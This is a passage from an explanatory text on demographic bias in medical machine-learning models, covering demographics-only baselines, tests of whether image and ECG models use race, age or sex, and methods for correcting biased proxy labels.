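An and colleagues did this for kidney disease, using 14,040 retinal photographs from UK Biobank. They trained one set of five models to detect low eGFR calculated from creatinine, and another set to detect low eGFR calculated from creatinine and cystatin C. They tested each set on its own label, then both on recorded diagnoses of chronic kidney failure. The table gives the AUCs.

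| Inputs | Creatinine models, own label | Combined models, own label | Creatinine models, diagnosis | Combined models, diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (ResNet) | 0.649 | 0.742 | 0.677 | 0.707 |
| Photographs (EfficientNet) | 0.668 | 0.758 | 0.690 | 0.712 |
| Photographs processed with a blur filter | 0.681 | 0.737 | 0.699 | 0.688 |
| Photographs with enhanced contrast | 0.651 | 0.724 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
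| Photographs with age, sex and ethnicity | 0.747 | 0.798 | 0.745 | 0.749 |

When each set of models was tested on its own labels, the models trained on the combined equation scored 0.072 higher on average. But the labels differed, and the combined equation's may have been easier to predict. When both sets were tested on the diagnosis, the average gain was 0.014 and not statistically significant (p = 0.136). The five differences imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.01 to 0.04, which excludes a gain as large as 0.072. An and colleagues conclude that the quality of what the models had learned probably stayed the same.

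The model that also received age, sex and ethnicity scored highest in every column. Age and sex are terms in both eGFR equations, so adding them gives the model part of the formula used to calculate the label. Among the creatinine models, its AUC exceeded that of the best photograph-only model by 0.066 on the eGFR label and by 0.046 on the diagnosis. Some of that advantage is legitimate, because kidney failure is more common in older people. However, An and colleagues report no model that used only age, sex and ethnicity, so their results do not show whether adding photographs improved on predictions from those traits alone.

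The same ambiguity affects other labels. *Application of Deep Learning to Retinal-Image-Based Oculomics for Evaluation of Systemic Health*, a review, describes a model for anaemia whose AUC was 0.74 with retinal photographs alone and 0.88 when its developers added race, age, sex and blood pressure. The label also depends on sex, because the haemoglobin cut-off for anaemia is 12 grams per decilitre of blood in women and 13 in men.

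A recorded diagnosis of kidney failure is also a proxy. It depends on who gets tested, and doctors commonly base it on an eGFR calculated from creatinine. The diagnosis therefore shares errors with the creatinine label and may favour models trained on that label, which could hide a real benefit from cystatin C. Determining whether that benefit exists would require measured GFR.

### Estimating a missing baseline from published counts

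Readers can sometimes construct a rough baseline that the researchers left out. Bhak, Lee and colleagues (*Diagnosis of Chronic Kidney Disease Using Retinal Imaging and Urine Dipstick Data*, 2025) trained a network to detect an eGFR below 60 from retinal photographs taken at a South Korean hospital. Its AUC was 0.90 on held-out people from the same hospital and 0.77 on 58,284 people from another centre. The simplest comparison model used urine tests as well as age and sex, so it was not a demographics-only baseline.

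The paper gives the number of people with a low eGFR on each side of age 65. At the second centre, 257 of the 492 people with a low eGFR were 65 or over, compared with 4,946 of the other 57,792. Predicting a low eGFR for everyone aged 65 or over would identify 52% of the cases and wrongly flag 9% of the others, which gives an AUC of 0.72. A model with exact age and sex would very likely do better, so most of the network's AUC of 0.77, and possibly all of it, could be achieved without a photograph. At the first hospital the same rule gives about 0.75, well below the network's 0.90. The photographs may have added more there, or the network may have detected something specific to that hospital, such as which department's camera took the picture.

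Bhak and colleagues also evaluated their best model by age group. The model combined photographs, urine tests, age and sex. Its sensitivity was 0.86 and its specificity 0.88 overall, but these were 0.78 and 0.71 in people aged 65 or over, even with a separate threshold for that group. The researchers recommend that older people continue to have routine blood tests.

### Removing age and sex from the inputs

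Researchers sometimes retrain a model without age and sex and treat an unchanged score as evidence that the model doesn't depend on them. *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) describes a model that predicts complications from patients' blood tests over time. Removing age and sex changed its median AUC of 0.740 by 0.002, and the researchers concluded that its performance came almost entirely from the laboratory measurements.

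That conclusion doesn't follow from the removal alone, because blood tests such as creatinine and haemoglobin differ by age and sex, and a model can infer much of the removed information from them. An unchanged score shows only that the two columns were redundant. A demographics-only baseline instead keeps the demographic traits and removes everything else.

The study's AUCs within age bands are better evidence. The median was 0.70 to 0.71 in the three older bands and 0.76 in the youngest, so age differences between the bands cannot explain most of the model's performance.

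### Brain scans and sleep

Raimondo, Bi and colleagues ran the baseline in *Can we predict sleep health based on brain features?* (January 2026) and found that it did about as well as the full models. They used 4,677 measurements from the brain scans of 28,088 UK Biobank participants to predict seven self-reported sleep traits, including insomnia, napping and snoring. To make the task easier, they generally compared people at the extremes, such as those who usually had trouble sleeping and those who rarely or never did.

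The best models' balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy in the two classes, was between 0.50 and 0.59, where 0.50 is chance. Raimondo and colleagues then trained the same kinds of model on age and sex alone, and these did about as well for most traits. Models trained on scans were better at predicting sleep duration, while those trained on age and sex were better at predicting daytime napping and how easily people got up in the morning. The researchers had not tuned the models for age and sex, so tuning might have improved the age and sex results.

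Two models can score equally while using different information, so Raimondo and colleagues also ran two statistical tests on the scan models' predictions. With one, they found that age and sex partly drove the best models for every trait except being a morning or evening person. With the other, they rejected, for every model, the hypothesis that age and sex drove it entirely. The scans may contain a little separate information about sleep, but the study gives no strong evidence that they predict it independently of age and sex.

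The baseline also cannot show why age and sex predict a label. For the snoring label, participants reported whether a partner, relative or friend complained about their snoring. Someone who sleeps alone may snore without anyone complaining, so if older women more often live alone, the answers would reflect label bias as well as any real difference in snoring.

If age, sex and race alone predict the target well, that isn't necessarily a fault. *Predictive modelling using neuroimaging data in the presence of confounds* (Rao, Monteiro and Mourao-Miranda, 2017) defines a confound as a variable that affects the images and whose association with the target differs between the training sample and the population where people will use the model. If older people are sicker to the same extent in both groups, age is not a confound by this definition. The practical objection is then the cost of an MRI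 scan, since a clinic can just ask for someone's age.

Blood proteins also improve prediction less than one might expect from their number. In *Bias in Machine Learning Associated With Weak Baselines, Data Leakage*, Ellis and Patel examined all 607 disease outcomes defined in UK Biobank. For most outcomes, a model using age, sex and education had an average AUC within 10% of that of a model that also used blood protein measurements. The 10% margin is generous, because it includes a rise in AUC from 0.70 to 0.77, which could matter to patients.

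### Fifty blood tests from an electrocardiogram

In *ECG-LabWAS*, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) reported a model that screens for abnormal results in 50 laboratory tests from a ten-second, single-lead electrocardiogram (ECG). They trained it on emergency patients at Stanford and tested it, without retraining, on 115,921 patients in a second hospital's database. They counted high and low results as separate abnormalities, and 33 of the 89 met their criteria at both hospitals. At the second hospital, the AUC was 0.838 for high NT-proBNP, 0.731 for high creatinine and 0.710 for low potassium.

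To check whether the model detected each abnormality separately, the team measured how often abnormalities occurred together, using the φ coefficient (the correlation between two yes-or-no variables). The average absolute φ across pairs of abnormalities was 0.12 in the blood tests and 0.25 in the predictions. In one extreme case, a pair's φ was 0.07 in the blood tests and 0.59 in the predictions. A single component accounted for 59% of the variance in the 33 scores.

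For example, if every abnormality has a correlation of 0.35 with one shared cause and the abnormalities are otherwise unrelated, any two of them have a correlation of 0.35², or about 0.12. If a model could detect only the shared cause, its predictions for different abnormalities would be perfectly correlated. The more it relies on the shared cause instead of signs of each abnormality, the more correlated its predictions are.

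Liu and colleagues suggest that the shared cause is how ill the patient is overall. Age could also be a shared cause, because it affects both the ECG and many blood tests. They acknowledge that ECGs carry information about age, but they report no demographics-only baseline and did not assess performance in subgroups, so their results do not distinguish between the two explanations.

They did score the model within groups defined by another blood test, which works like scoring within age bands. The AUC for low sodium fell from 0.631 to 0.557 among patients with low chloride, and the AUC for low calcium fell from 0.658 to 0.550 among those with low albumin. The AUC for high troponin, a sign of heart damage, stayed higher, at 0.713 in patients with normal creatinine and 0.672 in those with abnormal creatinine. The model also detected a signal specific to low potassium, since its potassium score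 predicted the condition clearly better than any of the other scores did.

Another result suggests that age and sex are not the whole explanation. The researchers combined the predictions for two blood tests into a score with three levels. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of dying in hospital were about five times as high for patients at the highest level as for those at the lowest. But the score matched the one calculated from real blood tests in only half of the ECGs. The model evidently detected illness, though not necessarily the abnormalities named in its labels.

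*SignalMC-MED* (Gustafsson, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to suspect that age contributes to the kidney results. Gustafsson and colleagues compared several models on the same Stanford emergency data, using ten minutes of ECG and a light-based recording of the pulse. The best model predicted age with a correlation of 0.84 and sex with an AUC of 0.84. Of eight laboratory values, it predicted eGFR best, with a correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.41 for blood urea nitrogen, another marker of kidney function. Of the eight, only eGFR has age and sex in its formula. Urea also depends on diet and hydration, which may explain part of the difference. The paper lists no demographics-only model that could show how much demographics contribute.

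Liu and colleagues had the data for such a check, with age and sex for every patient and race for most. Their Stanford test set contained only 158 Black patients. About 22 of them would have high creatinine at the overall rate, fewer than the 30 cases they required for a reliable estimate. The second hospital's data included 15,884 Black patients, enough to score the more common abnormalities separately.

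### How often the baseline is missing

Reviews of the field show that demographic checks are often absent. *Risk of Training Diagnostic Algorithms on Data with Demographic Bias* (2020) examined 65 papers on diagnostic algorithms. Twelve described the age or sex of the people in the data, and only three evaluated or discussed their results in relation to those traits. The review did not count demographics-only baselines. Haggerty and Poterucha (2023), in *Moving From PQRST to AI*, cite a review of 53 ECG models, which found that researchers had tested 34% of them on data from another institution or period. Their summary of that review gives no figure for demographics-only baselines.

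Among the studies above that predict laboratory values from photographs or ECGs, Gerrits and colleagues compared their networks with age and sex alone. The studies by An, Bhak, Liu, Gustafsson and their colleagues did not report such a comparison. These few studies are not a representative sample, but they include work from 2025 and 2026, so the omission is not limited to early papers.

Missing data explain only some of this. In *Completeness of reporting of clinical prediction models developed using supervised machine learning*, 117 of 152 studies reported at least participants' age and gender, so most teams could probably have fitted a baseline. Demographic reporting is worse for public image collections. *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* (2025) found that competition organisers reported sex for 29.9% of tasks and average age for 18.3%. Entrants cannot fit the baseline if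 organisers release no demographic data for individuals.

Some developers also treat a model's ability to predict age and sex as a sign of quality. *Beyond Sensor Data* (2025), which presents a model of behaviour recorded by wearable devices, used age prediction to choose among early designs because demographics predict many health conditions. This is a convenient way to find a model that captures a lot about a person, but it favours models that predict age well, so a demographics-only baseline is more important when those models are later used to predict disease.

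Running the check first takes little effort. In *Evaluating clinical and neuroimaging predictors for cognitive-behavioral therapy outcome in obsessive-compulsive disorder*, the researchers tried to predict patients' outcomes from age alone and from sex alone as a check on their brain-scan models. Age predicted outcomes no better than chance. Sex predicted remission with 59% balanced accuracy. This result was not statistically significant, but the researchers still balanced the sexes in the training data for remission and left the test data unchanged.

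## Testing whether the model relies on group information

A model that performs no better than a demographics-only baseline may still work differently from it, so a reviewer may also need to find out what the model does with group information. Models often encode traits that they barely use. A model encodes a trait if a researcher can read the trait from its internal representation, the list of numbers it computes from an input before making a prediction, and it uses the trait if changing that information changes its output.

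### What clinical data reveal about patients

In 2022, Gichoya and colleagues drew wide attention to this problem by training networks to recognise self-reported race in chest X-rays, which expert radiologists apparently cannot do. Researchers have since found group information in many other kinds of clinical data.

Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues matched 844 Black and 844 white intensive care patients on age, sex, diagnosis and severity of illness. In *Bias in vital signs?* (2025), they report that a model given only heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation could tell the two groups apart with an AUC of 0.74. Pulse oximeter readings contributed most. The AUC was 0.72 with heart rate, breathing rate and oximeter readings, but fell to 0.60 when arterial blood samples replaced the oximeter. The error that makes oximeters read too high in many Black patients therefore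 helps a model to identify them.

Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types*, trained neural networks to distinguish patients with public insurance from those with private insurance. They used only X-rays labelled as free of disease, and they excluded patients aged 65 and over because older Americans usually have public insurance. The best network had an AUC of 0.70 on data from Boston and 0.68 on data from Stanford. The best model given only age, race and sex reached 0.59. Blacking out any one of nine squares in the image barely changed the result, so the signal is spread across the X-ray. It might come from equipment, hospital procedures or the physical effects of poverty. It might also come from unlabelled illness, because Medicare, one of the two public programmes in the study, generally covers people under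 65 only if they have a long-term disability or kidney failure.

*Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (Chen, Verma and colleagues, November 2026) is the largest survey so far, covering 1.3 million tissue slides from 257,322 patients in New York. The average AUC was 0.83 for sex, 0.73 for age group and 0.66 for race. Results varied widely between organs. For race, the AUC ranged from 0.53 in the pancreas to 0.79 in skin. Comparing only patients with similar diagnoses lowered the averages by just 0.01 to 0.02. The researchers note that these results do not show that a clinical model uses the information.

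Some of these results depend on other characteristics that differ between the groups. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022) trained networks to tell white from non-white patients in heart ultrasound videos. When both groups were half male, the AUC was 0.57. The team then increased the share of men in the white group and the share of women in the non-white group, and the AUC rose to about 0.84, roughly the same as for recognising sex. A similar experiment with age reached 0.85. A list of each patient's diagnoses alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.62.

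Within one hospital, the source of the group information makes little difference to label bias. The offset appears in the predictions whenever the model can infer the group, whether from age, illness or something specific to race. The source matters more when another hospital uses the model, because the same groups may have different ages and illnesses there.

### Why encoding does not establish use

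Researchers usually measure encoding with a probe. They freeze a trained disease model and replace its last layer with a new one trained to predict the trait from the same internal representation. Gichoya and colleagues found that such probes could recover race from disease models, and concluded that the models were likely to use it.

A probe can read race perfectly from a model's representation even when the model doesn't use race to predict disease. Suppose the representation consists of two numbers, u and v. The disease layer computes u + v, and the probe reads race from u − v. Raising u by 1 and lowering v by 1 changes the race reading by 2 but leaves the disease score unchanged.

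In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021), Glocker, Jones and colleagues tested the method by applying the same probe to four networks, including two that had not been trained on X-rays. The table gives the AUC for recognising each racial group in Stanford X-rays.

| Network under the probe | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
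| Disease model trained on all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease model trained on white patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Network trained on everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Untrained network with random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The probe recovered race about as well from a network trained on everyday photographs as from the disease models, even though that network cannot have learned to use race in diagnosis. A successful probe is therefore necessary but not sufficient to show that a model uses race.

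### Resampling the test set

A gap in error rates between groups can arise because the groups in the test set differ in age or in how common the disease is. To check for this, a reviewer resamples the test set, including some patients more than once, so that every group has the same size, age distribution and disease rate. If the gap disappears, these differences probably caused it.

Glocker and colleagues did this for two labels, "no finding" (a healthy X-ray) and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). In the Stanford data, Black patients were on average five to eight years younger than the other groups and had effusions less often. The table's figures come from the study's published version, *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023), and use one threshold for all patients.

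| Label and test set | True positive rate, white | True positive rate, Black | False positive rate, white | False positive rate, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No finding, original | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| No finding, resampled | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Effusion, original | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Effusion, resampled | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.21 | 0.18 |

A false positive for "no finding" is a sick patient whom the model classifies as healthy. The gap in these errors closed after resampling, but the model still missed more effusions in Black patients. Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that the model used race to detect effusions, though they caution that their methods could miss weak effects.

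Matching on age can also hide a problem. If a model wrongly treats youth as a sign of health and Black patients are younger, the model will miss a larger share of sick Black patients than of other sick patients. Matching removes the racial gap, but the model still makes the same mistake with young patients of every race. A reviewer should therefore also check for gaps by age before dismissing a gap by race.

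### Shortcut testing

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, developed a test that varies how strongly a model encodes a trait. For age, it works as follows:

1. Add a second output to the disease model that predicts age from the same internal representation.
2. Train many versions. In some, training rewards the representation for carrying information about age, and in others it penalises it, with varying strength.
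3. Use a probe on each version to measure how well it encodes age.
4. Measure how much each version's true and false positive rates change with age.
5. Check whether versions that encode age more strongly also have larger gaps.

A consistent relationship in the last step indicates a shortcut. Because some use of age is medically justified, Brown and colleagues call the trait's effect a shortcut only if it widens gaps between groups without considerably improving performance.

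They trained 125 versions of a model that detects effusions. In the original data, patients with an effusion were only three years older on average than those without, and how strongly a model encoded age was weakly correlated with how much its performance differed across ages (rank correlation 0.22). The team then dropped some patients to widen the age difference to 11 years, and the correlation rose to 0.67. The model's AUC also rose, from 0.882 to 0.901, so a reviewer who looked only at accuracy would have preferred the data with the stronger shortcut. When the team instead balanced the ages of patients with and without an effusion, the correlation was not significant.

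Measuring only how well the model encoded age would have been a poor way to tell whether it relied on age. Among versions that encoded age about equally well, the rates changed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age with balanced data and 47% with the skewed data.

The test also detected a shortcut through race in a model that detects enlarged hearts. Some versions that encoded race less strongly had smaller gaps and were just as accurate. The test did not detect a shortcut through age in a skin disease model. Changing how strongly that model encoded age had no significant effect on how much more often it missed acne in older people, although it encoded age strongly and patients with acne were 18.6 years younger on average than the others. Brown and colleagues suggest other possible causes of this gap, including acne that looks different in older people and proxy labels that are less accurate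 for some groups.

The method requires retraining the model many times, and it detects whether a shortcut is present but doesn't measure its size. It can also mislead if the retrained versions vary too little in how strongly they encode group information, or if a group is too small to estimate its error rates reliably.

### Removing or altering the trait

The most direct way to test whether a model uses a demographic trait is to change the trait and see whether the output changes. With text, researchers can rewrite the input, as Islev and colleagues did when they switched the gender cues in applications. X-rays are much harder to edit this way, so researchers usually remove the trait from the model's internal representation instead.

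*Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this for 24 traits and illnesses in six image networks, four trained on everyday images and two on medical ones. The researchers used a linear regression to predict the representation from each trait, subtracted the predicted part, retrained the final disease classifier, and recorded how far its AUC fell. Sex was the easiest trait to read from the representation, with an AUC of 0.94, but removing it lowered the disease AUC by less than 0.001. Race had an AUC of 0.83, and removing it lowered the disease AUC by 0.0015. Heart failure was harder to read, with an AUC of 0.77, but removing it lowered the disease AUC the most, by 0.018. How strongly a trait was associated with the disease label predicted these drops far better than how strongly it was encoded.

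A small fall in AUC does not rule out harmful use of the trait, because AUC measures ranking across all patients. For example, a model might have an AUC of 0.80, with normally distributed scores for sick and healthy people. If it then lowers the scores of one-fifth of patients by 0.2 standard deviations because of their group, its AUC falls by less than 0.001. But if it had flagged 80% of the sick people in that group, it now flags 74%.

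Error rates at a fixed threshold are more sensitive. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*, erased sex, race and age together from two networks' representations of Stanford X-rays. The resulting models still called sick patients under 40 healthy more often than sick patients in the largest age group, but the gap fell from 16.7 to 5.4 percentage points with one network and from 13.6 to 10.1 with the other. The AUC for disease fell by 0.01 to 0.02. But among patients aged 80 or over, the first network went from missing a slightly smaller share of sick patients than in the largest age group to missing a slightly larger share.

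Attempts to remove group information rarely remove all of it. Both studies removed only the information a linear model can use. Small neural networks could still recover sex almost perfectly from some of the altered representations, so a more flexible disease classifier might still use it. Removal can also discard real evidence of disease, since heart failure changes the appearance of the chest.

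### Corrected models in other hospitals

Developers can also train a model to avoid gaps between groups. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, compared standard training with five alternatives, some of which give more weight to disadvantaged groups or penalise the network for encoding the demographic trait. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital and tested them on data from that hospital and others.

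At the first hospital, the rate of missed enlarged hearts under standard training differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80 or over. The best corrected models closed that gap with a similar AUC. However, for the "no finding" label, models with smaller gaps in error rates had larger gaps in calibration, so the same predicted probability corresponded to different actual frequencies in different groups.

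The improvements did not reliably carry over to other hospitals. In five of the 16 combinations of disease label and trait that Yang and colleagues examined, models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. In three more, smaller gaps in Boston were only weakly associated with smaller gaps elsewhere. An earlier version of the study, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023), describes a "no finding" model trained at Stanford that called sick men and women healthy about equally often. In Boston, that error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men.

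Developers with data from only one hospital may be making a mistake if they choose the model with the smallest gap there. Across 42 combinations of outside dataset, label and trait, choosing the model that encoded the trait least gave smaller gaps on average. Kim and colleagues found that whether a network encodes a trait is a poor guide to whether it uses it, which seems to conflict with this result. However, they compared different traits within the same network, whereas Yang and colleagues compared many models on the same trait. In the five combinations for which Yang and colleagues report figures, stronger encoding went with larger gaps, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.82. These correlations do not prove that encoding caused the gaps, because the same training settings could affect both.

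### When the test labels share the bias

Most of these tests compare predictions with recorded labels, so they can miss this reliance if the test labels have the same bias as the training labels. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each include 100 with a disease. Doctors record all 100 cases in group A but only the 60 most severe in group B. A model that recognises the group can learn a stricter rule for group B and match every label. The test would then show no missed cases or false positives in either group, even though the model misses 40 of the 100 sick people in group B.

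A model that ignored the group and found all 200 sick people would look worse, because 40 of its correct detections would count as false positives under the labels. Its measured false positive rate would be 4.3% in group B and zero in group A.

Resampling does not help, because it changes how often each patient appears, not the labels. Shortcut testing would be misleading. Weakening the model's encoding of the group would push it towards a single rule for everyone, and any single rule that finds the severe cases would show a gap between groups when measured against these labels. A reviewer might then choose the version that encodes the group most strongly. Testing the model at another hospital would expose the error only if doctors there recorded the cases that the first hospital's doctors missed.

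A reviewer could still find out whether the model uses the trait by altering it and comparing the two outputs, which requires no labels. If the reviewer changed a mildly ill patient's group from A to B, the model would stop flagging that patient. But the reviewer could not tell from the labels that this was a mistake. Removing the trait would even lower accuracy as measured against those labels, which would make the group look like useful medical information.

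Glocker and colleagues acknowledge that resampling cannot correct label errors, such as the systematic misdiagnosis of one group, and that fixing these would require carefully re-annotating the data.

These tests can therefore supplement a check of the label but not replace it. If a reviewer had reference measurements for a random sample of patients, they could compare the groups' labels at equal reference values, then rerun the tests with the measurements in place of the labels. In the example, the model that uses the group would have a true positive rate of 60% in group B on the rerun tests, and the model that ignores it would have a rate of 100%.

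## Replacing or correcting the label

A developer who finds label bias can remove the offset from the training labels or try to limit how much of it reaches the predictions. Removing it is better where possible, so using a different label or correcting the existing one comes first, followed by choosing the inputs more carefully and, last, constraining the model's errors.

### Changing the label

The simplest remedy is to train on a less biased label, as the maker of the cost algorithm did when it added health to its label. This works if the records already contain a more direct measure of the target condition.

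A 2021 study tried replacing the label for knee osteoarthritis, a disease that damages the joint. Radiologists grade its severity from X-rays on the Kellgren-Lawrence scale, which runs from 0 to 4 and was developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. Stress or other causes outside the knee might add to their pain, or their knees might have damage that the grade misses. The explanation matters because surgery can treat a damaged knee but not stress.

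The researchers had X-rays and pain questionnaires for 4,172 people who had osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. They trained a neural network on 2,877 of them to predict reported pain from the X-ray alone, and tested it on the other 1,295. They then measured how much of the gap in pain between groups remained among patients with equally severe disease, judging severity first by the radiologists' grade and then by the network's score. The gaps are in points on a 100-point pain scale.

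| Groups compared | Gap in pain | Gap at equal grade | Gap at equal network score | Explained by grade | Explained by network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9.7 | 6.1 | 9% | 43% |
| Lower and higher income | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 16% | 32% |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.7 | 8% | 30% |

The network's 43% had a 95% confidence interval of 33% to 56%. The network also predicted individual patients' pain better than the grade did, with an R² of 0.16 compared with 0.10, though both figures are low.

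A network could shrink the racial gap without finding any damage, by recognising Black patients and predicting more pain for them. The researchers checked for this and found that the network predicted pain better than the grade did within every racial, income and education group, so it had learned more than group membership. But that does not show how much of the 43% came from recognising race.

In a more informative experiment, they retrained the network without any Black patients, so it could not have learned that Black patients report more pain. It still explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did, or about a fifth of the gap. Networks trained on the same number of people, including Black patients, explained 4.9 times as much as the grade. The researchers credit the diversity of the training data, which may have let the network learn kinds of damage that are more common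 in Black patients. Recognising race could also account for part of the difference.

Knee X-rays also contain patterns unrelated to the knee, which might come from a particular clinic's equipment or patients. Dartmouth Health describes a study in which networks used the same collection of X-rays to "predict" whether people avoided beer or refried beans. When the knee-pain researchers trained their network on data from four of the five study sites and tested it on the fifth, it explained 31% of the racial gap on average, compared with 7% for the grade. Site-specific patterns therefore explain at most part of the result.

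The main objection is that reported pain is a proxy too. Grote and Keeling (2022), in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, point out that the researchers treated the pain score as the truth and assumed, without giving a causal explanation, that the extra pain originated in the knee. Quintero, Jahn and colleagues (2025), in *Ethnic differences in pain, function, and catastrophizing in South Florida adults*, note that ethnicity is associated with differences in how people with knee osteoarthritis report pain and cope with it.

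How much this matters depends on the target condition. If the target is the pain a patient feels, a questionnaire is about as direct a measure as any. If the target is damage that surgery could repair, stress or heavy physical work could offset the label by raising one group's reported pain at the same level of damage. A network given only X-rays cannot detect stress, but its predictions can still include the offset to the extent that it can recognise the group from the images.

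Knee replacement usually goes to patients with both severe pain and severe disease on an X-ray. Using the network's score in place of the radiologists' grade would raise the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify from 11% to 22%. The researchers call this analysis speculative because they did not observe how doctors choose patients for surgery. Patients with worse network scores were somewhat more likely to have a worse radiologists' grade later, which suggests that the network detects some real damage. To find out whether the new label selects the right patients, researchers would have to compare how much surgery helps those with high and low scores.

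A new label needs the same checks as the old one, because the developer may have exchanged one offset for another.

### Measuring the condition in some people and correcting the rest

Where no better label exists for everyone, a developer can take a reference measurement from a random sample of people and estimate the offset by comparing the groups' labels at equal reference values. Writing δ̂ for the estimate, the corrected label is L − δ̂A, and a model trained on it learns

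E[L − δ̂A | X] = E[D | X] + (δ − δ̂) · P(A = 1 | X)

Only the error in the estimate remains. The developer has to know each person's group to correct the training labels, but the finished model does not need that information as an input.

The table shows the effect of a wrong estimate in the earlier worked example, where δ is 2 and the inputs reveal both the group and a medical test that accounts for half the variance of the condition.

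| Estimated offset δ̂ | Offset left in the labels | R² on the condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no correction) | 2 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| 2 (correct) | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | −1 | 0.33 |
| 4 | −2 | 0.17 |
| 5 | −3 | 0.09 |

Even a rough estimate of the offset helps if it has the right sign and is less than twice the true value. At twice the true value, the model is as inaccurate as it was without correction, but the error now disadvantages the other group.

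A worse mistake is to estimate the offset from the difference in average labels, which also includes any real difference in disease. In the cost study, Black patients cost $902 a year more than white patients on average, but $1,801 less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. If the target is the number of conditions, the right correction adds $1,801 to each Black patient's label. A developer who assumed that the groups were equally sick would instead subtract $902 to make the averages match, which would leave Black patients' labels $2,703 too low and increase the bias by 50%.

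Applying the same correction to everyone in a group also fails when the offset affects only some of them, as when G6PD deficiency lowers HbA1c in carriers. Adding the average shortfall of 0.14 percentage points to every Black man's result would leave the carriers' results about 0.76 points too low and make the other men's slightly too high. The group averages would look right, so the developer should also compare individuals' corrected labels with their reference values, using people outside the sample that produced the estimate.

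Diagnoses need a different correction because a yes-or-no label has no number to subtract from. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) models how the label arises. One of its examples is diabetes in the United States, where an estimated 29% of diabetics without health insurance are undiagnosed, compared with 16% of those with insurance. If doctors miss the same share of cases at every level of risk, dividing the chance of having a diagnosis by the share of cases that are diagnosed gives the chance of having diabetes. A 10% chance of having a diagnosis then implies a 14% chance of having diabetes for someone without insurance (0.10 / 0.71) and a 12% chance for someone with it (0.10 / 0.84).

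Mikhaeil and colleagues assume instead that doctors mostly miss the milder cases. In their model, each person has an unobserved severity. People whose severity is above one threshold have diabetes, but they are diagnosed only if it is also above a second, higher threshold. This second threshold is higher for uninsured people than for insured people. The researchers can't determine the thresholds from diagnoses alone, so they set them using the published estimates of missed cases.

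The method was tested on a national health survey that measured blood sugar and asked about diagnoses. Ordinary regressions trained on the diagnoses underestimated the risk of diabetes. Adding insurance status as an input made the predictions worse, because the regression learned that uninsured people have fewer diagnoses. The corrected model did better than both regressions, and its predictions closely matched those of a regression trained on true disease status.

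The method depends on outside knowledge of the measurement process. In a simulation of arrests as a proxy for offending, Mikhaeil and colleagues deliberately used wrong values for how strongly arrests depend on behaviour and how much actual behaviour differs between heavily and lightly policed neighbourhoods. Either mistake reduced accuracy, but a wrong value for the difference in behaviour did more to make errors vary by neighbourhood. They recommend repeating the analysis over a range of plausible values when the true ones are uncertain. If the list of people selected for treatment changes a lot within that range, the developer does not know enough to correct the label.

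### Leaving out inputs

If a developer can't correct the label, removing some inputs may keep part of the offset out of the predictions. Under a test from Zanger-Tishler and colleagues, an input should be removed if, among people alike in the other inputs, it is correlated with the proxy but is either uncorrelated with the true outcome or correlated with it in the opposite direction. This version of the test applies to models that are linear in the input.

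The reason is that a model trained on the proxy uses each input in whichever direction predicts the proxy. If the true outcome runs the other way, using the input moves the prediction further from the truth. The general result behind the test is

(squared error of the fuller model) − (squared error of the smaller model) = G − 2C

where both errors are averages measured on the true outcome. G is the amount by which the extra input reduces the squared error on the proxy, and C is the average covariance between the fuller model's predictions and the true outcome among people alike in the other inputs. G is never negative, so whatever the input adds to the prediction of the proxy counts against it here. The input is worth keeping only if C is more than half of G. When the two correlations have opposite signs, C is negative and the input does harm. It can also do harm when the signs agree, if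 its relation to the true outcome is much weaker than its relation to the proxy.

Among patients with the same recorded illnesses, past medical spending may have a positive correlation with future spending but a zero or negative correlation with need. Suppose one of these patients spent much less than another last year because the nearest clinic is far away. That patient will probably spend less next year too, but is no healthier and may have illnesses that no doctor has recorded.

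Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the idea on the data released from the cost study. They trained two models to predict the following year's costs. The larger model used 150 inputs covering patients' current health, past costs, age, sex and race, while the smaller one used 128 inputs covering only current health. They then counted how many of the patients each model selected had at least three chronic diseases that year. At every programme size they considered, the smaller model selected more of these high-need patients and more Black patients.

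That is a strong result for a remedy that takes almost no work, but it has limits. The released data are synthetic, to protect privacy, and only approximate the statistical relationships in the original records. The researchers also removed all 22 inputs at once, so the comparison does not show whether past costs, race or something else caused the harm. The measure of need came from diagnoses, which may miss more illness in Black patients.

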